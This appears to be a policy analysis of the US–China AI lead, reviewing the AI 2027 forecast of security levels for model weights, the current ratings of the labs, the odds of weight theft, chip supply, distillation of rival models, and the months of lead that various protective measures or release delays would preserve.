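### The AI 2027 forecast and how it has fared

Dean splits RAND's scale into one for weights and one for secrets. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from stealing its best model in under two months. It reaches a given level for secrets if the attacker gets no more than one of the ten most valuable kilobytes of the company's research information from the past month. Ten kilobytes is about four pages of text.

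Dean says that stealing secrets takes about a million times less data than stealing weights, but his figures of 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month differ by a factor of two billion.

His projections for the leading American company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain, are:

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
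| Security of secrets | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Staff with access to important secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, leaking to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed of AI research compared with no AI help | 1.05× | 1.3× | 2× | 5× | 25× | 1,000× |

The large security improvement in 2027 comes after the Chinese theft. In the scenario, the American government finds out within a month and helps OpenBrain secure itself. Going from level 3 to level 5 security for weights takes about 12 months, much faster than RAND's five years, because Dean assumes a top-priority government effort and AI systems that are better than people at security. Even so, OpenBrain's research is already going 25 times as fast in August 2027, months before the company reaches level 5. Level 5 for secrets may come later, since Dean gives a date of 2028 in his text but lists it by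 December 2027 in his table.

Dean's forecast for weights has held up fairly well so far. He expected level 3.3 by December 2026, and a report that month, discussed below, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. He was slightly too optimistic, but the difference probably means little on such a rough scale. He also defines levels more strictly than RAND does, so the two numbers aren't quite comparable.

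Nobody has published a rating for secrets to compare with his 2.4. Dean doubted that American companies would improve their office and staff security enough by the end of 2026 to stop a well-funded criminal group from stealing a few pages of text. The companies have since tightened both, but outsiders can't tell whether that is enough.

Dean was least accurate about China. He expected the government to begin merging the country's AI companies into one national project around mid-2026, but in late 2026 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were still releasing competing models. His prediction that Chinese companies would stay about six months behind until the theft was more accurate, since six months is close to the measured gap. The most important prediction, the theft itself, is not due until early 2027.

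The bottom rows on staff are based on little evidence. Dean started by assuming that 0.5% of American employees with access leak to China, which he considers roughly consistent with the share of spies among the most important Manhattan Project staff. He also surveyed ten people at a security workshop in January 2025. On average, they gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had tried to prevent it.

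If each researcher has the same independent chance of being compromised, a 51% chance of at least one compromise in a group of 200 means that each person's chance is about one in 280. A group of 2,000 would then almost certainly include someone compromised, while a group of 100 would have about a 30% chance of including one. These figures rest on ten people's guesses, but the effect of group size is large enough to explain why Dean and RAND want fewer people to have access.

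### Where the laboratories stand

The Financial Times published the most recent assessment on 4 December 2026. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, security assessments put both companies "at or just below" RAND's level 3. The Financial Times report relies on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes both as below level 3. The difference matters because level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, so a company just below it may not be safe even from them.

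In every version of the report, the companies are far from able to stop state hackers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) says they lack sufficient protection against sophisticated state-backed attacks.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reached a similar conclusion earlier in the year, putting leading AI companies broadly at level 3, with some measures from higher levels. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a list of approved programs, which is a level 4 measure, and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic enforces those limits through its network, while level 4 calls for enforcing them in hardware. OpenAI has made less information public, and the evidence for both companies comes mainly from their own reports.

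The companies have also tried to keep out spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises another Financial Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and tented areas in its offices. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its most advanced AI laboratory.

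Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing in November that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join. These precautions mostly target insiders, whom the experts RAND consulted generally regarded as a serious risk. They fit a company trying to secure its place at level 3.

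Several known incidents suggest that everyday security is weaker than the ratings imply. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview on the day of its limited launch, through access Anthropic had given a contractor. As far as is publicly known, the group didn't obtain the weights. Anthropic could therefore shut the group out, which would have been impossible if the group had copied the weights.

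No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. The closest precedents are leaks. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time. Meta's language model leaked online in 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of a model that came close to GPT-4. In September, American agencies issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distillation, not of stealing weights.

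The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Participants in the January 2025 workshop gave a 47% chance that the American government would learn of a theft of weights within a month, and it might not announce what it learned.

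Suppose thefts happen every two years on average and four in five stay secret. The chance of no theft in a two-year period is then 37%. Hearing of no thefts during that period raises it only to 45%.

The size of the lag is better evidence. If a Chinese company had used stolen weights in its products, its models should have jumped close to the American frontier, but the best Chinese models have stayed roughly six to eight months behind on broad tests. This makes commercial use of a stolen frontier model unlikely, though an intelligence agency could still have stolen one and used it only for its own hacking or shared it with a few researchers.

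The risk of theft may be rising even if defences stay the same. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. AI helps defenders find and fix flaws too, so the net effect is unclear. But a thief that steals a model with strong hacking skills could use it in the next attempt, which the constant rate in the simple model does not account for.

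Even RAND's lower security levels rely on encryption to protect weights, and its reliability is also uncertain. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah. A joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread.

### Could anyone keep out a state for two years?

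People sometimes mean different things by "state-proof" security. One demanding version is an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail over two years. Dean's 95% chance of defeating each two-month attempt would be less strict if a state made 12 independent attempts over two years, because the chance of defeating all of them would be only 54%.

Sceptics doubt that any company could reach 80% for a file that people use every day. They think even the measures at the top of RAND's scale wouldn't be enough, and that no company would adopt them anyway, because cutting researchers off from the internet and replacing most suppliers would nearly stop its work. They want developers to put more effort into limiting the damage after a theft. The history of state hacking supports the sceptics. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among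 the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security.

Weights are worth trying to protect because they are unusually easy to contain. They sit in a few known places, and most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the whole file. Even delaying a theft helps, since a two-year-old model is worth much less to a follower than a new one.

Security professionals lean towards the sceptics, at least about what companies will do voluntarily. Dean reports a poll of 27 participants at a workshop in November 2024:

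- 78% agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model from an American company before 2030, and 7% disagreed.
- 63% agreed that no company would successfully reach level 5 for its weights without government help and either a legal requirement or strong legal incentives.
- 56% doubted that the government could secure an entire frontier AI effort to level 5 in under six months, even with a dedicated budget of more than $100 billion.

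People who attend AI security workshops probably worry about theft more than most, and the sample is small. Still, the smaller group in January 2025 gave a 41.5% chance that a computing cluster as large as OpenAI's planned Stargate would reach level 5 before 2028.

In the simple model, with a structural lag of 13 months, a 90% chance of preventing theft for two years gives an average lead of 12.6 months, and an 80% chance gives 12.2. If the sceptics are right and the chance is only 20%, a theft would succeed about every 15 months and the average lead would be 8.7 months. The disagreement therefore changes the average lead by about four months. It matters far more for a leader that plans to pause for two years, because the chance that no rival steals its best model in that time is anywhere from 20% to 90%.

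The sceptics' case is strongest for a model that serves the public, which RAND also thought nobody could fully protect, and weaker for one that a company uses only for its own research. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with the riskiest internal models and protecting them to level 4 or higher. This would be less disruptive than securing a whole company and would let it test stricter rules on a smaller scale.

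Protecting only the unreleased models would still preserve part of the lead. If thieves can take a model only once it is *a* months old, the lag falls to *a* instead of zero, and the average lead becomes

*a* + (1 − e^(−*h*(*L* − *a*))) / *h*.

With one theft a year and a structural lag of 13 months, protecting the newest models from theft for three months raises the average lead from 7.9 to 9.8 months. A company could achieve that even if it could not protect the models it sells.

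## What followers can do on their own

Even if leaders stopped every leak, followers would still have their own chips, researchers and data. Chinese companies are short of chips but have good researchers, and with enough time and money they can replace part of what they copy with their own work. A leader that stops a leak therefore gains fewer months than the leak was saving its followers.

### Chips, made at home and abroad

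By 80,000 Hours' figures, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China but produces about 50 times as much. Chinese companies' use of American chips explains much of the difference. These chips should supply two-thirds of the companies' computing power by the end of 2027. Without them, the companies would have a third as much, and the American advantage would be about 48-fold. At the thirteenfold yearly growth implied by IFP's figures, a 48-fold advantage equals a lead of 18 months, and a 16-fold advantage equals 13. American chips therefore shorten the lead by roughly five months, nearly as much as IFP estimates for distillation. This is approximate because the two-thirds is a forecast and the 16-fold advantage is a current figure. Laboratories can't recover those months through secrecy, but governments might through export controls.

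Chinese companies' biggest source of American chips is renting time on them in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. ByteDance also runs a cluster in Norway. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

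Chinese companies also buy chips legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards, which fall just under the export limits. Washington approved sales of the stronger H200 in January, but Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers. Smuggling is harder to measure. One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, equivalent to about 3,600 H100s at their launch price.

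Chinese chipmakers were far from replacing these supplies in 2025. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that developers had trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models on Western hardware. In 2024 Huawei made about 200,000 of its main AI chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million to China, most of them weakened to meet the export rules. Fewer than half of the chips made at SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, worked, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. Memory is another limit, since Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips, according to 80,000 Hours.

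Switching to Chinese chips also takes time. In 2025 officials urged DeepSeek to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but no training run succeeded, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training. R2 had been expected in May but was still unreleased in mid-August, when Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) appeared. This suggests that the attempted switch delayed R2 by at least three months.

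ByteDance did better, completing the pre-training of an open model, Seed-OSS, on Chinese chips in the same year. Zhu Wenjia, a manager in ByteDance's AI division, Seed, reported this in a talk that *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) summarises in Chinese. ByteDance plans to train larger models in the same way.

### Researchers and original methods

China is much closer to the United States in talent than in chips. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours says that more of them now stay to work there. Most of those who left have not returned. In a study Qian cites, 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Qian estimates that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do. The shortage of chips also puts researchers off because they can try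 fewer ideas.

DeepSeek looks for promising beginners. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, report that the company prefers people born around 1998 with no more than five years' work experience.

Chinese teams produce original methods that others adopt. Zhu's examples from ByteDance include VeRL, reinforcement learning software that many other developers now use, and Hyper-Connections, a design that gives information several parallel paths through a model, which DeepSeek later built on. In October 2025 ByteDance researchers published Ouro, a model that runs through the same layers repeatedly. According to press reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a similar design. If those reports are right, leading developers now use some ideas that came from followers.

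### Replacing a rival's answers

Interconnected, a blog whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, argues that Chinese companies distil mainly because they lack good training data. China has no real equivalent of American firms such as Scale and Mercor, which pay engineers and consultants to write and grade examples. One Chinese team tried local suppliers and found their data too poor to be worth the money.

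The blog predicted that independent companies such as Moonshot would depend most on copying, because giants such as Alibaba have data from their other businesses. Anthropic's September disclosure is evidence against this, since Alibaba was by far the largest collector. Either shopping data is a poor substitute for examples of programming work, or copying is so cheap that even companies with alternatives do it.

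A follower that can't copy can buy examples from experts. AI Proem reported second-hand that a new set costs about $10 million and part of a resold set costs $1 million to $2 million. The follower can also write its own tasks and build its own practice environments, but this is slower. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting the tasks is now often the hardest part, especially when each needs a carefully designed environment.

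A follower can also use its own larger model as the teacher. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), developers already use distillation widely in post-training. Generating the examples is cheap. Lambert thought a fine-tuning set of 200 billion tokens very reasonable, and Zhu suggests a developer may have to generate ten tokens of synthetic data for each one it keeps, which would mean generating two trillion tokens. At the $2.37 per million tokens that ByteDance charges for Seed2.0 Pro, this would cost about $5 million.

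The same method is far more expensive for pre-training. Zhu cites industry guesses that leading companies pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic. Generating 1,000 trillion tokens to keep 100 trillion would cost about $2.4 billion at ByteDance's price, which a start-up could hardly afford. Training the teacher model also takes time, perhaps three months for a large run, and the teacher has only the knowledge that the follower has already trained into it.

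Learning from other companies' open models costs a follower little more than the computing. Lambert points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that the developers of leading open training recipes have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers. If so, losing access to Claude hurts a follower less than one would expect from Claude's test scores. He also thinks distillation is becoming less important, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. As post-training grows, distillation becomes more valuable only if it also saves computing in reinforcement learning.

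| Substitute | Cost in money | Cost in time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert data | $1 million to $10 million a set | One or two months' wait for resold sets | Few good suppliers in China |
| Own tasks and environments | Mostly staff, with no public price | Probably months | Needs scarce experts |
| Own larger model | About $5 million for examples, plus the cost of training the teacher | About three months for the teacher | Teacher has no skills the follower lacks |
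| Other companies' open models | Little beyond computing | Probably weeks | Best open models also trail the frontier |

A follower can also switch to another leader's closed model. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* repeats a claim by The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on Astra's outputs for models they released in October. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cites anonymous sources who said Anthropic's new defences had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI, though nobody has published technical evidence. OpenAI dates the campaign it disrupted to July, before those defences, so they probably didn't prompt all of the collection.

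These substitutes reduce what the leader gains. If copying makes a follower's chips *k* times as effective and the substitutes would make them *m* times as effective, closing the channel adds

12 × ln(*k*/*m*) / ln(*g*) months,

where *g* is again the yearly growth of the frontier's effective compute. The table uses thirteenfold growth.

| What copying is worth | What substitutes would do | Months gained by closing the channel |
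|---|---|---|
| 4 times the chips (6.5 months) | Nothing | 6.5 |
| 4 times the chips (6.5 months) | Double the chips' effect | 3.2 |
| 4 times the chips (6.5 months) | Triple it | 1.3 |
| 1.9 times the chips (3 months) | Raise it by a quarter | 2.0 |
| 1.9 times the chips (3 months) | Raise it by half | 1.1 |

Nobody has measured *m*, and it probably rises as a follower builds up suppliers and experience. Interconnected predicts a "temporary setback" for the companies that rely on copying. Even if a follower's own examples were perfect substitutes, making them would take computing power. A follower that diverted a fifth of its computing power to this would lose about a month.

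### ByteDance's refusal to copy

In July 2026, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, announced a ban on distilling any model that ByteDance did not make, including open ones. This extended an older ban. According to AI Under Heaven, ByteDance distilled OpenAI's products until 2023 and then banned the distillation of all closed models. Comparing ByteDance before and after July 2026 would therefore miss most of the effect of giving up distillation, so a better test is to compare it with Chinese rivals that distilled other companies' models.

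ByteDance has much more money than the start-ups. According to 邓 and 张, Bloomberg reported in May that ByteDance's managers were considering raising capital spending to $70 billion this year. Yet Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, notes that several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation have overtaken ByteDance's models. Some staff consider the refusal to distil one reason for the lag, according to 世界新聞網's *反擊美相關指控 張一鳴：字節跳動內部拒絕AI模型蒸餾*, a Chinese-language news report. Zhu said in December that the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic was still fairly clear. He also said that adding a few trillion tokens of distilled data quickly improves a model's ability. The five companies collected about that much from Claude, according to the estimate based on Lambert's tokens per exchange.

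In ByteDance's own tests, its Seed2.0 Pro model was weakest at practical software work. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models* reports that in February 2026 the model reached gold-medal scores in mathematics and beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in programming contests, but scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, then about five months old, on three of five tests of practical software work. Followers most want Claude's outputs for that kind of work, whereas a large model can learn mathematics largely by trial and error, as R1-Zero did.

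The comparison has several confounds. ByteDance keeps nearly all of its models closed, so it gets less help from outside programmers than its open rivals do. It also devotes much of its computing power to serving customers, who used an average of more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June. Staff had argued for years about whether to start distilling, and managers checked their use of other companies' models, so the ban may have been imperfect. ByteDance's lag is evidence that copying helps, but it doesn't show how many months copying saves.

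### The delays of autumn 2026

In late November 2026, Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). New American limits on renting chips could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027.

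These delays have two causes that are hard to separate. The rental rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for arrangements larger than roughly 750 H100s. Operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get one, so many existing contracts could continue until mid-February. The rule cannot have done much to delay a model planned for November, although some suppliers may have pulled out early. The safeguards explain the delays better, but Z.ai was also trying to train a model about four times as large as the one behind GLM-5.4, which it released instead.

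Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to as much as nine months if distillation becomes still harder, but the article doesn't explain how anyone calculated this. Moonshot's own expectations allow a rough check. Between releases, a company's lag grows by a month each month, so on average it is half an interval longer than on release day. Going from six months between releases to 12 therefore adds three months to the average lag, which would raise the article's starting range of three to six months to six to nine. But this assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas chips and that other Chinese companies are as exposed. Moonshot is already looking for chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs. It has also begun to distil models from Google and Meta.

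The American lead was probably growing before the chip rule took effect. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. Zhang Chi, who worked at ByteDance's Seed lab from 2025 to 2026, also thinks the gap is widening, according to his interview in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. ByteDance says it doesn't distil, so defences against distillation can't easily explain what he saw there.

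The next year may show whether chips or copying matters more, because the companies depend on them to different degrees. ByteDance says it doesn't copy but uses chips abroad, so the rental rule should hurt it and the safeguards against copying shouldn't. DeepSeek has copied on a large scale and is trying to move to Huawei's chips, so the safeguards should hurt it more. Moonshot is exposed to both. If ByteDance falls behind as much as Moonshot does, chips are probably the main cause.

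### A strong position without a rival's outputs

No Chinese language model is a clear example of success without copying. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all appear in Anthropic's disclosure. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to its own design changes, but outsiders can't check that.

A follower with plenty of its own data may have little need for the outputs of a rival's models. The closest example is ByteDance, which owns TikTok and whose video data is, in Interconnected's view, at least as good as Google's. In February 2026 it released Seedance 2.0, a video generator that went viral in China and drew praise abroad, including from Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for ‘agent era’*.

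Seedance, ByteDance's video model, is weaker evidence about language models. Its viral success doesn't measure how far it lags behind its rivals, and Anthropic could not have noticed any copying of video models because Claude doesn't generate video. No Chinese company has an archive of expert programming work comparable to ByteDance's archive of videos, so followers are most likely to need a rival's outputs when building language models.

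### Close behind, or always second

Some Chinese AI leaders worry that copying will keep China in second place. AI Under Heaven cites a Chinese report that paraphrases Zhang as saying that distillation merely reproduces what Claude can already do, so it can narrow the gap but will hardly let a company overtake. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to original work. Zhu adds that a team that mixes copied data into post-training can no longer tell how good its own pre-training was and doesn't learn how to construct such data itself. Interconnected suggests that whoever is ahead might therefore even want to tolerate some copying.

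The Chinese government seems less worried. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that Beijing encourages distillation because it makes AI cheaper to use in manufacturing. In August the Communist Party's theory magazine, Qiushi, defended distillation as a legitimate technique. Companies short of chips can also reuse one expensive answer from an American model many times.

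The worry about staying second should matter more to a leader the further ahead it looks. Suppose that closing a channel adds two months to the lead but also pushes followers into better research, so their effective compute grows faster than the frontier's. If the frontier grows thirteenfold a year and the followers fourteenfold, they win back about a third of a month each year and need almost six years to recover. At sixteenfold growth, they need about two years. A leader that wants a year or two for safety work, as Amodei does, would still gain from closing the channel. There is also little sign so far of the faster progress that Zhang hopes for. ByteDance has refused to copy closed models since 2023, and companies that copied them have overtaken it.

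## Which closure buys the most time, and at what cost

Of the leaks that American developers can close themselves, stopping distillation would preserve the most months of lead and show results soonest. The table compares the three channels. For scale, it also includes the American chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle, which only governments can cut off. "Published" marks an estimate from another source. "Arithmetic" marks a figure calculated with either the months-equivalent formula, using thirteenfold yearly growth, or the simple theft model.

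| Channel | Gain if closed completely | Gain in practice | How fast followers adapt | What one failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 6.5 months (published), or 2 to 3 (arithmetic) | 1 to 4 months if every leading provider matches Anthropic's reported cut (arithmetic) | Weeks to switch provider (unconfirmed reports), three months to train their own teacher (guess) | Traces that stay useful for about seven months (arithmetic) |
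| Ideas | Under 5 months (arithmetic) | 0.5 to 2.5 months (arithmetic on a guessed delay) | Unknown | Up to 3 months for a method that doubles efficiency (arithmetic) |
| Weights | 3 months of a 13-month lead, if thefts would otherwise succeed every two years (arithmetic) | Unknown | At once | The whole lead, which takes up to 13 months to recover (arithmetic) |
| American chips | About 5 months (arithmetic) | Depends on licences (unknown) | Unknown | Little for any one shipment |

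Securing model weights ranks first if someone is about to steal them and last otherwise. It adds nothing to today's lead, because the best Chinese models show no sign of having been built with stolen weights. But a theft would shorten the lead more than any other failure in the table, and the loss grows with the lead.

Protecting outputs would also have the fastest effect. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that defences against distillation will probably affect some Chinese developers sooner than chip limits will, because they slow the post-training behind interim releases. Limits on rented computing would affect the large pre-training runs that flagship models need. The Commerce Department will review the rental licences case by case, so the five months in the last row could shrink considerably.

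The defences seem to work on the part of the output they target. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Programming is still exposed, because customers have to see the model's code and commands.

How long the gain lasts depends on how much followers will pay for a replacement. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra says the company prefers to distil because hiring people to write examples is slower and much more expensive. If Chinese companies distil for the same reason, they could replace much of what they lose once they decide to pay experts in China.

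### Why the months do not add up

The table treats each channel separately, but a leader's outputs also reveal some of its ideas. A long programming session, for example, shows how the model divides up a task and when it checks its work. Knowing the leader's ideas also makes its outputs more useful to a follower. CNAS notes that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often, and a follower that knows how the leader trains its models will choose better.

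Suppose copied outputs make a follower's chips four times as effective, as IFP estimates, and leaked ideas make them twice as effective. If the two gains are independent they multiply to eightfold, and

12 × ln 8 / ln 13 = 9.7 months.

That is close to the maximum for the two channels together, because the doubling is a generous assumption. If methods improve threefold a year, a follower loses a doubling only by learning of every method almost eight months later than it does now. Strict secrecy would more plausibly cause a delay of three to six months.

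The next table shows what the leader gains under four assumptions about how the channels relate.

| How the channels relate | Close outputs only | Close ideas only | Close both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.5 months | 3.2 months | 9.7 months |
| Outputs also supply half of what leaked ideas give | 4.9 | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| Outputs also supply everything that leaked ideas give | 3.2 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Outputs are worth fourfold only with the ideas, and threefold without | 6.5 | 4.6 | 9.7 |

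In the third row, strict secrecy about ideas gains nothing until the leader has protected its outputs, because the follower can work out the same ideas from those outputs. In the last row, by contrast, each closure gains time on its own, but closing both gains only 9.7 months, while the separate gains add up to 11.1.

ChinaTalk's estimate fits the overlapping cases better. It puts Chinese companies' total gain from drafting only slightly above the 6.5 months for distillation, even though drafting also includes leaked ideas, theft and cheap second-hand data. This is one analyst's judgement, and ChinaTalk may instead think the other routes are small.

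If the two channels are independent, closing both would lengthen a 6.5-month lag to about 16 months. That falls within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible, though Anthropic's range also depends on tighter chip controls.

Stolen weights give the thief both the model's outputs and its ideas, so after a theft, separate defences for outputs and ideas add little to the lead until the stolen model is out of date. If thefts succeed every two years on average, the gain from those defences shrinks from three months (a lead of 9.5 months instead of 6.5) to about 2.2 months.

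### What the leader pays

These are all gross months. The leader also loses some time by defending itself, and the cost differs a lot between channels.

Blocking distillation mainly costs revenue. If Anthropic lost the reported 5 to 7% of its revenue and cut its computing power by the same share, the formula gives a loss of 0.2 to 0.3 months of lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since other customers are waiting. Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud, says it won't have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The lost revenue therefore barely reduces the gain of one to four months from blocking distillation.

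Secrecy about ideas is much more expensive, because researchers work more slowly when they can't see each other's results. RAND doesn't put a percentage on the slowdown it expects at its higher security levels, and Aschenbrenner's 10% was a supposition he made for the sake of argument. The cost also accumulates while the gain doesn't. If security slows the leader's progress in methods by a share *s*, and the follower keeps its own pace, the leader loses

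12 × *s* × ln 3 / ln 13 months a year,

which is about half a month a year for a 10% slowdown. If security slows training runs as well, the loss is 12 × *s*, or 1.2 months a year.

| Slowdown from strict security | Months until it cancels a gain of 0.5 months | Months until it cancels a gain of 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, methods only | 12 | 58 |
| 10%, everything | 5 | 25 |
| 25%, methods only | 5 | 23 |
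| 25%, everything | 2 | 10 |

At the low end of the estimated gain, strict secrecy about research would leave the leader worse off within a year. At the high end, it would leave the leader better off for several years if the slowdown stayed small. Both are worst cases, since the follower would probably slow down too. Still, of the three channels, ideas is the only one where the net gain could easily be negative. A developer can limit the slowdown by applying strict rules only to its few most valuable methods, though it has to guess which those are.

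The less disruptive ways to protect model weights, such as keeping the file on a few servers and limiting how fast data can leave them, hardly affect how researchers think or talk to each other. Isolating a model that customers use is more disruptive, but a leader can postpone that by protecting its unreleased models first.

Security also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company is being careful. A separate IFP report, on how the United States could prepare to manage automated AI research, recommends measures for both security and outside scrutiny. It calls for government help for companies against distillation and agreed guidelines for protecting weights. It also calls for companies to publish information about how far they have automated their research, and for Congress to protect whistleblowers and require incident reports.

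A company can keep its training methods secret and still let an auditor learn how often a model ignored its instructions. Compartments inside the company are a bigger problem, because fewer employees then know enough about any one project to notice that something is wrong. This makes the lead less useful if the company wants the time for safety work, though the loss can't be measured in months.

### Slowing down when the follower slows too

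ChinaTalk argues that slowing AI development is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people believe, even if China doesn't slow down. It concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China in order to regulate.

The first limits what companies put into research, for example by capping computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up a good part of the lead, but not all of it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's computing power, so giving up a large share of the chips shortens the lead less than one might expect. By the formula, a leader that halves its computing power eventually loses 3.2 months. If it started with IFP's 16-fold advantage, its lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.2 if followers keep copying as effectively as now, or from 13 months to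 9.7 if they can't copy at all.

Giving up three-quarters of the chips would mean losing 6.5 months, enough to wipe out today's lead if copying kept its full value, but copying helps a follower less as it catches up because there is less left to copy. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that some experts compare Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison overstates how much companies with their own chips and researchers depend on the leader, since they would keep advancing, more slowly, if the leader stopped.

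The second policy makes companies wait longer before releasing models so that they can test for dangers. ChinaTalk points out that this isn't pacing, since capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before. It expects the delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it.

Suppose a follower stays 6.5 months behind the newest model it can copy, and its own work keeps it within 13 months of the leader's best model.

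| Extra months that leaders hold models back | Lag behind the newest unreleased model | Lag behind the newest released model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 13 | 3 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 |

Delaying release by up to 6.5 months has the same effect on the true lead as closing the outputs channel by the same amount, and the leader doesn't have to catch anyone copying. The gap between the models on sale stays the same. With longer delays, the follower relies on its own work instead of copying, and its public models begin to catch up with the leader's. This happens sooner if followers have good substitutes for copying. With a structural lag of 9.5 months, it would happen after a delay of only three months.

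Release delays have to apply to all the leading companies, or followers will copy from whichever one releases first. ChinaTalk expects delays and limits to hurt the American companies' income, but doesn't think the lost sales would necessarily go to Chinese ones. Delays also keep useful models from everybody else. A long delay fails one of IFP's five criteria for a good policy, which is that it should slow the spread of existing capabilities as little as possible.

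IFP also warns that a growing gap between a company's internal models and those available to the public could concentrate power in that company. Delaying releases doesn't prevent theft, and a follower that stole an unreleased model would gain more from it because the delay would have left it further behind.

### How long a pause could hold

The most explicit model of a follower that slows with the leader comes from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and in his model a follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds an amount *a* each month. Diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader by any route, closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap *G*. The follower's speed is therefore

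*a* + δ*G*.

If the leader halts, diffusion fades as the gap closes and the follower has to finish on its own research. With constant *a*, it catches up after

ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ months.

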